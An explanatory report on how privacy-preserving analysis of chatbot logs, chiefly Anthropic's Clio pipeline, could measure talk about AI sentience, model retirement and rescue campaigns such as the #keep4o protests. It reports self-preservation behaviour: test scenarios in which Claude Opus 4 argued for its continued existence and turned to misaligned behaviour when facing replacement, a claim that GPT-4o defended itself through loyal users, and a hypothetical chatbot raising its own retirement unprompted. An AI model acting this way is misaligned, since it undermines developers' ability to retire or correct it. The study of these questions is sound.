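# What privacy-preserving analysis of chatbot logs can show about AI sentience, shutdown and rescue talk

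## The question, the themes and the records

Methods for privacy-preserving analysis of chatbot logs let an AI developer study its users' conversations without its researchers reading them. Software, usually a language model, processes the conversations, and the researchers see only counts, labels and summaries of grouped conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published such studies.

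The same methods could in principle measure how often people talk to chatbots about the chatbots themselves, including whether they feel anything, what happens when a company switches a model off, and whether somebody should prevent that. Sometimes the chatbot brings the subject up. Developers hold the records that would show how often these conversations happen, but it is much less clear whether anyone can get the answer out without exposing users. The count would measure only what was said, so neither a high number nor a low one would show whether a model has feelings.

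### What a chat log holds and who reads it

A chat log is the stored record of messages between a user and a chatbot, kept in order and normally with the account, the time and the model that answered. Only the full sequence shows who mentioned a subject first. Keeping the full sequence also makes a log sensitive, because one long conversation can contain a diagnosis, an employer's name and a draft letter to a spouse.

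In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises consumers who let it use their chats to improve Claude that it will de-link the data from their user IDs before any review and limit access to a small number of staff who work on training. Staff who enforce the usage policy, however, can start from a suspicious group of conversations and go on to review individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduced the company's log-analysis tool of the same name.

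Courts can also order companies to share these records. In January 2026 a US federal judge affirmed an order that OpenAI give 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs to news organizations suing it for copyright infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample is a random draw of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and developer traffic. OpenAI had objected, surely correctly, that a whole conversation reveals far more than a single prompt and its answer. But the lawyers want the logs as evidence in a copyright case and have no reason to count talk about sentience.

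Publishing chat transcripts with the names removed can leave people identifiable. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it released 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their work. The participants had consented. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that a language model with web search could re-identify some of the 125 scientists interviewed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tried a different method on the same scientists' interviews, but a human had to judge each match, so the true success rate is uncertain.

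*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews, and one version of it never asks the model to identify anyone. The model first infers what public traces a person in that occupation tends to leave, then picks out relevant details in the transcript, then searches the web for works that fit. The search led to a named individual for 61 transcripts. Some of these identifications may be wrong, because the dataset contains no true identities to check them against. Ordinary chat logs are more intimate than these interviews about work, and their writers have not agreed to publication, as the interviewees had.

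Some real transcripts are public in research collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Anthropic points out that these capture only specific contexts and uses. For other conversations, the developer releases either an aggregate or nothing.

### The three themes

The *sentience theme* is talk about whether the chatbot has feelings or experiences, including claims by the chatbot that it does. For example, a user might ask whether it gets bored of answering the same thing all day, or a chatbot might remark, while helping with a recipe, that it truly enjoys these evenings.

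The *deprecation theme* is talk of a model being retired, replaced, switched off or deleted. For example, a user asks where the old version has gone, or a chatbot warns a user that a newer model will soon replace it.

The *rescue theme* is talk of saving, copying, freeing or campaigning for a model. For example, a user might ask for help with a petition to keep a model running, or a chatbot might suggest that the user paste its "memories" into a file and load them into another system.

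In the first example of each pair the theme is user-raised, and in the second it is model-raised.

These definitions are hard to apply to some conversations. Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a household robot begs its owner not to shut it down. The chapter contains all the keywords but falls outside all three themes because the robot is a character. The conversation counts if the user then asks whether the chatbot feels the same way, or if the chatbot shifts from describing the robot's situation to describing its own. Long role-play is borderline, and two careful readers will probably disagree about some of it. A student's philosophy essay on machine consciousness is easier to classify. It falls outside the themes because it concerns machines in general, unless the student ends by asking the chatbot, "and what about you?"

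A software developer's question about when a model retires belongs to the deprecation theme, even though it involves no sentiment. Developers reach models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Their software breaks when the model it uses is shut down, so they have good reason to ask a chatbot about retirement dates. For example, OpenAI's retirement schedule for developers lists two dated versions of its GPT-4o model for shutdown on January 14, 2027, with notice given on October 14, 2026. If a count of the deprecation theme doesn't separate out such questions, it could end up measuring software maintenance.

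Sixth Tone described a user who held a video funeral for GPT-4o, her "digital husband", on the day OpenAI retired it. Such grief belongs to the deprecation theme. It doesn't necessarily belong to the sentience or rescue themes, because a user can miss a model without believing that it suffered or asking anyone to bring it back.

The rescue theme also has borderline cases. A November 2026 petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, asks OpenAI to reverse its decision to retire a ChatGPT voice mode on December 11. It resembles a rescue campaign, but it aims to save a product feature, and its arguments concern work and accessibility. The strict definition excludes it, though an automated counter with loosely worded instructions would probably count it.

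### Two families of tool

Developers can look for talk of AI sentience, shutdown or rescue in two ways. The first is to group conversations without specifying what to look for. Clio does this by sorting conversations into clusters with similar extracted summaries and giving each cluster a title that analysts can read. The second is to count features that researchers defined in advance. For *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI ran classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Each classifier was a model instructed to decide whether a message or conversation showed a given feature, and the process returned only those decisions and kept no text. Grouping can reveal a theme that nobody thought to ask about, but it gives a figure for that theme only if enough similar conversations land in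 one cluster. Classifiers give figures only for the features specified in their instructions.

### GPT-4o and the retirement of models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users could have GPT-4o back (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A second dispute began in late September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation on sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had picked a different model.

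GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and it did so on that date. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts on the social network X from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than during the first removal.

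Protests continued after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a vigil of about thirty people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on February 28. In July a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. By October 11 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and a separate petition to release the weights for research had 472.

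By then, Anthropic had made roughly the promise that the coalition wanted from OpenAI. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, dated November 4, 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed about future models. Anthropic did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced generally neutral statements about its retirement, along with requests that included better support for users attached to particular models.

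The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model is still available to all paying users, and that it has a newsletter for its essays after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections. The company did not promise to keep other models available, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in line with the number of models.

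Some "retired" models are still available to users, which affects where conversations about their retirement would show up. A user can still discuss Opus 3's retirement with Opus 3, but after February 13, anyone who wanted to talk in ChatGPT about losing GPT-4o had to do it with the replacement.

Developers want to know how many users are distressed because a few dozen call for different handling than a hundred thousand. The number also matters for safety. Anthropic cites fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement, and turned to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Such tests are weak evidence of how often anything similar happens in ordinary conversations. Anthropic also gives a reason it calls the most speculative, that retirement might matter morally to the models themselves.

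According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, some researchers made a further argument about the protests, that GPT-4o in effect defended itself through its users. On this account, training on human approval gave the model a style that people found comforting, the comfort made them loyal, and the loyal users campaigned to keep it. This would work even if GPT-4o never mentioned its own retirement. It would be a different and more worrying finding if the model brought up its retirement unasked and asked for help. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether the user or the model raised the subject first.

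### Why campaigns cannot supply the number

The public record of the protests is large, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common protest was among users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written over nine days in August 2025. Lai warns that these people may not represent users who went through the change without posting, and that people may heighten their grief or anger when they write for an audience. Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts, which posted almost ten times each on average.

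Quiroz-Gutierrez converts OpenAI's figure, that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o, into about 100,000 people a day, assuming 100 million daily users. Campaigners dispute the percentage. According to 量子位, one petition objected that free users could not select GPT-4o at all and that ChatGPT kept moving everyone else to GPT-5. Even if the percentage is right, it doesn't show what people said to the model.

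A hashtag gathers the people who care most, so its posts overstate how common such feelings are among all users. But the posts also miss anyone who says these things only to the chatbot, as many people presumably prefer to, so they could understate the total instead. I see no way to tell from the posts which effect is larger.

The posts also cover different subjects from the private conversations. The most common theme among the posts Wu could interpret was OpenAI's handling of the controversy and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), followed by experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Because the hashtag means "keep 4o", nearly every post under it fits the rescue theme almost by definition, so the share that does is uninformative.

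Public posts are even weaker evidence of who started such talk. The user who held the funeral said that GPT-4o had asked her to think of its successor as their child. Even if she reported this exactly, the model may have volunteered the idea, or she may have just asked it how she was supposed to carry on. Her account leaves out the preceding messages, which the log would include.

### Four quantities

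The question "How common is this theme?" has at least four answers, even with a perfect log and agreed definitions. In one month, the 1,000 users of an invented service hold 10,000 conversations containing 100,000 messages. The deprecation theme occurs in 60 messages, spread across 20 conversations held by 5 users. The chatbot raised the theme first in 4 of those 20 conversations.

| Quantity | Count | Out of | Share |
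|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the theme | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| Conversations with the theme | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Users with at least one such conversation | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Conversations in which the model raised it first | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |

None of these shares determines the others. The 20 conversations could be spread evenly over the 5 users, or one person could account for 16 of them. The second pattern is plausible because OpenAI found high levels of affective use (use for emotional reasons such as support or companionship) in only a small group, even among heavy users. The share of users will also tend to be higher over a year than over a month, because one conversation is enough to count a person for the whole period, while the shares of messages and conversations need not change. The share in the last row depends heavily on its denominator, since the chatbot raised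 the theme first in 0.04% of all conversations but in 20% of those where the theme came up.

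## How Clio turns conversations into groups

Whether Clio can produce a figure for talk of AI sentience, deprecation or rescue depends on how it processes conversations before analysts see the results. The table lists the steps as Anthropic described them in 2024.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | Model used in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Claude.ai traffic | Draw at random | Transcripts in a standard format | None |
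| Screener (optional) | One transcript | Answer a yes-or-no question | Keep or drop | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Facet extraction | One transcript | Answer set questions about it | A short summary, a category or a score | Claude 3 Haiku; plain code for simple counts |
| Embedding | One summary | Convert meaning into numbers | A list of 768 numbers | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| Clustering | All the lists of numbers | Group nearby ones with k-means | Clusters of conversations | None |
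| Naming | 50 summaries from inside a cluster, 50 from nearby | Describe what sets the cluster apart | A name and a two-sentence description | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Privacy audit | Name and description | Score from 1 to 5 | Keep or remove the cluster | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Hierarchy | Names and descriptions | Sort under broader headings | A tree of clusters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all-mpnet-base-v2 |
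| Analyst's view | Clusters and their facets | Draw a map or a tree | Names, sizes and breakdowns | None |

Anthropic estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Facet extraction, in which a model reads every conversation, accounts for $45 of that. A developer could easily afford a new run for each new question.

### From transcript to summary

The sample comes from consumer accounts and leaves out business customers. Anthropic either draws conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of being selected, or draws individual replies and keeps the conversations that contain them. The second method favours long conversations, which affects any rate computed from the sample. For its 2024 survey of general use, Anthropic drew a million conversations directly.

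An analyst can narrow the sample with a *screener*, a yes-or-no question that Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answers after reading each conversation. Only conversations that get a "Yes" stay in the sample.

Clio then extracts *facets*, which are single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can count the messages, but for most other facets, Claude 3 Haiku reads the transcript and answers a question, such as what language it is in or how concerning it is on a scale of 1 to 5. The most important facet for clustering is usually the user's overall request, which the model describes in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.

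Suppose a user asks Claude whether it minds being replaced by a newer version. The summary might read, "The user asked how an AI system regards its own replacement." Clustering uses only that sentence, so anything it omits doesn't affect which group the conversation is placed in. But analysts can write their own facets, and could add one for who mentioned replacement first.

### From summaries to clusters

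To let a computer compare the summaries' meanings, Clio first uses the public model all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, and summaries with similar meanings end up close together.

Clio then applies k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k. It tries to minimize this quantity:

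$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of points in cluster $j$, and $\mu_j$ is their average position, or centre. The k-means algorithm tries to make the total squared distance between points and their own cluster's centre as small as possible. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average of its points and reassigns the points, repeating this until nothing changes. The result is usually a good division but not necessarily the best one, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

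Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. K-means also favours big topics, because it minimises the total squared distance between summaries and their cluster centres. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 summaries about Claude's retirement sit together at a distance of 1 from the centre of a large philosophy cluster. Giving them their own centre would lower the total by about 20. Suppose also that a cluster of 2,000 coding requests falls into two halves, and the centre of each half is 0.2 from the cluster's centre. Splitting that cluster would lower the total by 80, which is 2,000 times 0.2 squared. If k-means could add only one centre, it would therefore lower the total more by splitting the coding requests than by separating the retirement summaries.

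A higher k leaves more centres for small topics. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset and sometimes uses many thousands of clusters. It keeps the exact values secret because they would help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. Its cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, a theme found in 20 of 100,000 conversations would fill only a fifth of an average cluster, even if all 20 landed in it.

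Anthropic tried other clustering methods and preferred k-means, partly because conversations form a continuum with few natural gaps. That seems right, but it means many boundaries between groups are arbitrary. A conversation about Claude's replacement could reasonably be grouped with philosophy, questions about AI products or emotional support.

### Names, the privacy audit and the hierarchy

Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. For each remaining cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

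Comparing a cluster with its neighbours helps the model name a theme that has its own cluster. If retirement conversations formed a cluster next to a general philosophy cluster, the contrast would make the model more likely to mention retirement in the name. But a theme that makes up a small part of a larger cluster is likely to be left out. If 1% of a big philosophy cluster concerns Claude's retirement, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 random summaries mentions it (0.99 to the power of 50). Even if one does, it probably won't affect the name, because Anthropic instructs the model to reflect most of the summaries and not just one or two.

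Claude 3.5 Sonnet then audits each cluster's name and description for privacy, scoring them from 1, for text that could identify an individual, to 5, for text with no identifying details. A score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and Anthropic accepts scores of 3 or higher. In the examples given to the auditor, questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris score 5, while a request for help with a named bubble-tea shop's website scores 2. A cluster about wanting an old model back would presumably pass easily because it wouldn't identify anyone.

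A large run produces too many clusters to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions and uses k-means to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood, merges duplicate headings, assigns every cluster to one heading and renames each heading to fit the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this for each level, and the target number of clusters is always the same fraction of the number in the level below. With $L$ levels, that fraction is $(n_{\text{top}}/n_{\text{base}})^{1/(L-1)}$, where $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and top. For example, if a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the fraction is a tenth and the middle level has about 100.

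Specific subjects quickly disappear from the headings as Clio groups clusters into broader ones. In an example Anthropic gives from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put the conversation in a cluster about "deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life". Two levels higher, the heading was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which also covered a question about using less GPU capacity while training a language model. A chart of top-level headings therefore gives almost no indication of whether anyone discussed AI sentience.

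Analysts at Anthropic can explore the result as a tree or a two-dimensional map. When they select a cluster, they see its breakdown by other facets and how that has changed over time. They can also colour the map by, for example, the share of conversations in Spanish. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, they can't open the conversations in research runs. So a researcher who found a cluster called "Discuss AI shutdown and replacement" couldn't read a few of its conversations to see whether they were about Claude or a film.

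### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic checked each step separately by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The figure was 93% for the half drawn at random and 98% for the half that safety tools had flagged. Most of the trouble was with long conversations about several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests. For example, a summary of a long coding session could easily leave out a question about Claude's retirement asked at the end.

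The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. They found the titles accurate for 99% of the clusters from random traffic and 96% of those from flagged traffic. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. In a further check of 1,094 assignments in the hierarchy, 97% of the higher-level titles were accurate.

Errors can compound from one step to the next, so Anthropic also tested the whole pipeline on conversations whose topics it already knew. Staff chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Claude generated narrower topics within each, then wrote 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the topics. Anthropic then gave Clio the list of 20 broad topics, and Clio matched each cluster to the closest one. This put 94% of the conversations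 under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

On a second set of 19,488 synthetic conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the conversations. Some of the topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

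The 94% accuracy is good evidence that Clio can recover the overall mix of topics in a dataset, but very weak evidence about rare themes, because each planted topic made up about 5% of the data, or some 970 conversations. A theme that occurs in 0.2% of conversations, like the deprecation theme in the invented service above, would have appeared in only 39. Clio could have misplaced all 39 and lost just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

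The scoring was also too coarse. One of the planted topics was "Theological and philosophical questions". If some of those conversations had been about Claude's retirement, Clio would have received full credit for filing them under philosophy, even if no cluster name mentioned retirement. In a version of the test without the list of topics, Clio put a significant fraction of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Anthropic called this grouping valid but suboptimal.

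A more relevant test would be to hide, say, 50 conversations about model retirement among 100,000 realistic ones and see whether any cluster name revealed them. Repeating it with 100, 200 and 500 would show roughly how common the theme has to be before Clio finds it.

### How much private information gets through

To measure privacy, Anthropic ran its automated auditor on the same sample at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which Anthropic counts as containing private information. That share fell to about 1.5% for the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. Anthropic gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations in its discussion of the results but 25,000 in its list of runs.

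These results depend on the auditor, so Anthropic tested it too. Staff and models inserted fictional private details into some harmless cluster descriptions and left others unchanged. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 examples correctly.

Anthropic later commissioned a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from released clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the team could not identify any users in two weeks, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and found that its layers of protection can fail together. They argue that the Imperial audit does not rule this out.

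A good privacy score doesn't mean the measurement is accurate, and the two goals conflict to some extent. A description as vague as "Users discussed technology" would get a perfect privacy score of 5 but be useless for counting anything.

### Pointing the tool at deprecation talk

Analysts can choose a theme in advance and run Clio only on conversations that match it, rather than relying on the theme to form its own cluster. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic screened for conversations related to US politics, voting or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio then clustered the conversations that passed, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. Some were harmless, such as one about explaining the US political system. For others, staff ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and, in some cases, removed accounts.

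To study deprecation talk, the analyst would only need to change the question, perhaps to "Does the user or the assistant discuss an AI model being retired, replaced, switched off or deleted?" Suppose the true answer is "Yes" for 0.2% of a million conversations. Without a screener, those 2,000 conversations would be scattered among perhaps 10,000 clusters. A perfect screener would keep only those 2,000, which would then form about 20 clusters of roughly 100 conversations each. One cluster might contain developers checking retirement dates, another users mourning an old version, and another novelists planning a robot's last scene.

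In that run, the share of conversations that passed the screener would be the estimate of prevalence. Clustering would only show what those conversations contained.

Real screeners make mistakes, and the best wording for the screening question depends on the purpose. A loose question made sense for the election run because staff were looking for harms they hadn't anticipated, and irrelevant conversations would mostly end up in clusters they could ignore. In a count, every wrong "Yes" inflates the result. The question above would let in the novelist's robot conversation, so a stricter version would have to exclude fiction. Anthropic's 2024 validation covered summaries, concern scores and clusters, but it gave no error rate for the screener.

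Anthropic's later study *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used the same approach on a larger scale, starting with about 4.5 million conversations. The researchers removed those mainly about creating content, such as stories and blog posts, and kept those that a model classified as affective. They also removed role-play with fewer than four user messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, for Clio to analyze.

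The filter for content creation would be useful in a deprecation run because it removes a lot of fiction. But it goes by a conversation's primary purpose, so it would probably also remove one in which a novelist works on a chapter about a robot for an hour and then asks whether Claude feels the way the robot does.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) also reports the kind of check the election screener lacked. Three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and Anthropic compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% on the type of affective conversation.

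The researchers also checked for missed conversations. They had Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant, and found that 86% of the significant ones also fell into one of their affective categories. Clio's clusters showed that the rest often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which the researchers had meant to exclude. A deprecation study could also add a second, broader question to find conversations that the strict one missed.

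### Changes since 2024

Anthropic said when it announced Clio that it planned to move the tool to its latest models over time. The 2025 study used Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer the yes-or-no questions and write summaries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the clusters, but the clustering procedure stayed the same. The newer models are probably more accurate, but the 94% and 84% figures apply to the older ones.

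In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to three outside groups, at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analysis and sent back the aggregate results.

Anthropic says the 2026 prompts are substantially the same as those of 2024. Clio now merges some clusters that are too small to release on their own, so a released cluster can combine unrelated activities. In response to the Imperial team's finding, Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024, but the Stanford group's later data covered 153 countries.

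Anthropic's guidance for the outside groups is more cautious about Clio's results than the 2024 paper was. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that a difference in size between clusters may be due to chance. Each conversation still goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, then using clusters to see what each category contains.

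It also warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for anything except conversation topics, because the original tests of clusters didn't cover judgments about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Whether Claude claimed to have feelings is a judgment about the model's behaviour, so the 94% figure wouldn't apply to a cluster of such claims.

The wording of a facet can create a theme that isn't in the conversations. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is nothing to report. For example, "What does the assistant say about its own feelings?" would be a bad facet unless it allowed the answer "nothing". Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

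The outside researchers on the Stanford project tested their questions before running them on Claude's traffic. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed 17 facets for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* and tested each on ten random WildChat conversations. At first, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched the researchers' labels only 56% of the time. They revised the prompts until agreement reached 100%, then ran the facets on 10,000 more WildChat conversations to check that the answers varied enough to be useful. From the run on Claude's traffic, they received 891 clusters, each with its size, a description and a breakdown by the other facets.

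Perfect agreement on ten conversations is weak evidence, particularly since Shao and colleagues had tuned the prompts on the same ten. Even with ten fresh conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 25%. The method would hardly work for a rare theme. If deprecation talk occurs in 0.2% of conversations, ten random ones have a 98% chance of containing none, and a model that always answered "No" would pass. Researchers would have to search for real examples first, or write some.

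Another drawback of testing on WildChat is that its users lean towards casual and creative conversations. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, where such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

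## What the summarizing model leaves out

The question given to the summarizing model mostly determines whether talk about a model's retirement appears in the summaries that Clio clusters.

### The published prompt

Anthropic published the full prompt in 2024. It presents the transcript as a conversation between Claude and a user, then asks Claude 3 Haiku a question about it. For the facet that Clio usually clusters by, the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model must answer in English, in at most two sentences, and leave out all proper nouns and any personal information, such as names and locations. It must also skip openings like "Based on the conversation" and avoid mentioning Claude or the chatbot.

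Anthropic also writes the first words of the summarizing model's answer, a technique called prefilling. The model has to continue from "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the natural next word is a verb for something the user wanted. A remark the chatbot volunteered is hard to fit into that sentence.

Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic encourages more detail by asking for descriptive answers and telling the model not to hesitate over sensitive topics. One of its three sample answers mentions that the advice took several attempts to get right, and another mentions that the AI system refused. So Anthropic probably meant the line about the chatbot only to stop every summary from opening with "Claude helped the user", though a small model could still take it literally.

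The summarizing model doesn't follow the rules consistently either. Anthropic published six sample summaries of WildChat conversations, and three contain proper nouns (England, Minecraft and a game called Jailbreak). A fourth describes a caption about video marketing as one about digital marketing. A retired model's name might therefore appear in one summary and be left out of another, and an analyst couldn't tell why.

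### One conversation, traced

Suppose a user spends forty turns moving a shop's stock records into a new database with Claude's help. After they fix the last error, Claude remarks that it feels uneasy about its retirement next month. The user hadn't known about the retirement, and offers to start a petition asking Anthropic to keep the model running.

The summary would probably read, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to help move stock records to a new database and fix errors in the code." That is accurate and protects the user's privacy, but it omits everything relevant to the deprecation and rescue themes.

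| What happened | In the summary? | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wanted help with a database | Yes | Nothing |
| Claude voiced unease about its retirement | Almost certainly not | The question is about the user's request; the model should avoid mentioning the chatbot |
| Claude raised the subject unprompted | Almost certainly not | As above, and no instruction asks for the order of events |
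| The user offered to start a petition | Probably not | An offer isn't a request; "overall" favours the forty turns of coding; the limit is two sentences |
| The petition concerned a particular Claude model and was addressed to Anthropic | Almost certainly not | The ban on proper nouns, even if the petition itself got in |

Most of the omissions come from the question given to the summarizing model, which asks what the user requested. If Anthropic lifted only the ban on proper nouns, the summary might name the database software but would otherwise stay the same. A longer summary would be more likely to mention the petition, but Claude's unease still wouldn't answer the question.

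All of this is inferred from the wording of the 2024 prompts, and the summary above is a prediction, not actual model output. The prompts have changed little since then, but newer models may respond to them differently.

The prediction would change if the user had asked, "Can you help me write the petition?" That is a second request, and a two-sentence summary has room for it, so the summary might end with "and to draft a petition against the discontinuation of a software product". An analyst could then find the petition, but could not tell that the product was Claude or that Claude had raised the subject. The default facet therefore captures what users ask for better than what the chatbot volunteers, and a count based on it would probably understate talk raised by the model more than talk raised by users.

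When a summary does include the chatbot's words, it may attribute them to the user. In the WildChat example about concepts that are "epistemologically real", the user asked for a few such concepts without naming any. The summary describes the request as a discussion of concepts "such as time, money, rights", but those examples presumably came from the chatbot's reply.

### A question that keeps the retirement talk

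An analyst could replace the default question with something like this:

> Does the user or the assistant talk about an AI model being retired, replaced, switched off or deleted, other than as part of a story? If not, answer "None". If so, report in at most three sentences what the assistant said about it, what the user said or offered to do, and who mentioned it first. Report only what each of them said, not what the assistant felt.

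The analyst would also have to delete the prefilled opening and the instruction to avoid mentioning the chatbot. The analyst could narrow the ban on proper nouns to a ban on identifying people, places and organizations, with an exception for AI models and their developers, since the name of a model with millions of users doesn't identify anyone by itself.

For the invented conversation, the answer should then be close to "The assistant brought up its coming retirement before the user did, and said it was uneasy about it. The user offered to start a petition to keep the assistant available."

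Another, simpler way around the rules is to use facets with fixed answers, because Anthropic includes the instructions on names, length and the chatbot only when the answer is open-ended. One facet could be "Who first mentioned the retirement of an AI model: the user, the assistant or nobody?" A second could record whether anyone offered to help save the model. Fixed answers would lose the detail, but they would be easier to count.

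Anthropic has already found talk by the chatbot by changing the question it used Clio to answer. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes running Clio on 250,000 transcripts from early use to find conversations in which Claude showed signs of distress or happiness, then clustering them by apparent cause. One cluster concerned repeatedly failed technical assessments, and another concerned Claude struggling to understand itself and its limits. With the default question, many of the technical failures would probably have been grouped with ordinary requests for technical help. This is good evidence that Clio can detect what the chatbot expresses when an analyst asks about it, but it doesn't show how many such conversations the run missed.

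The same run shows why the proposed question ends with a warning about feelings. Anthropic wrote of "apparent distress" and called any connection to subjective experience unclear. But in the cluster descriptions, another Claude model wrote that the assistant "experienced significant distress". In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error viewpoint distortion, meaning that a summary presents what a speaker said as a fact. They found it in 20.8% of the summaries they studied. In a count of sentience talk, it would confuse a chatbot that claimed to have feelings with one that has them.

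### How often summaries drop things

Anthropic's reviewers found that summaries of random conversations were 93% accurate, but they checked only 100 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic asked reviewers whether each summary "accurately reflects the exchange". A reviewer who had read forty turns about a database could reasonably answer yes for the database summary above. The 7% failure rate therefore probably understates how often summaries omit passing remarks.

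Anthropic also noticed that the model sometimes left out some of a user's requests when summarizing long conversations, and that it typically kept the more harmful ones. This helps catch abuse, but it makes the summary more likely to omit a harmless request, such as help with a petition to save a chatbot.
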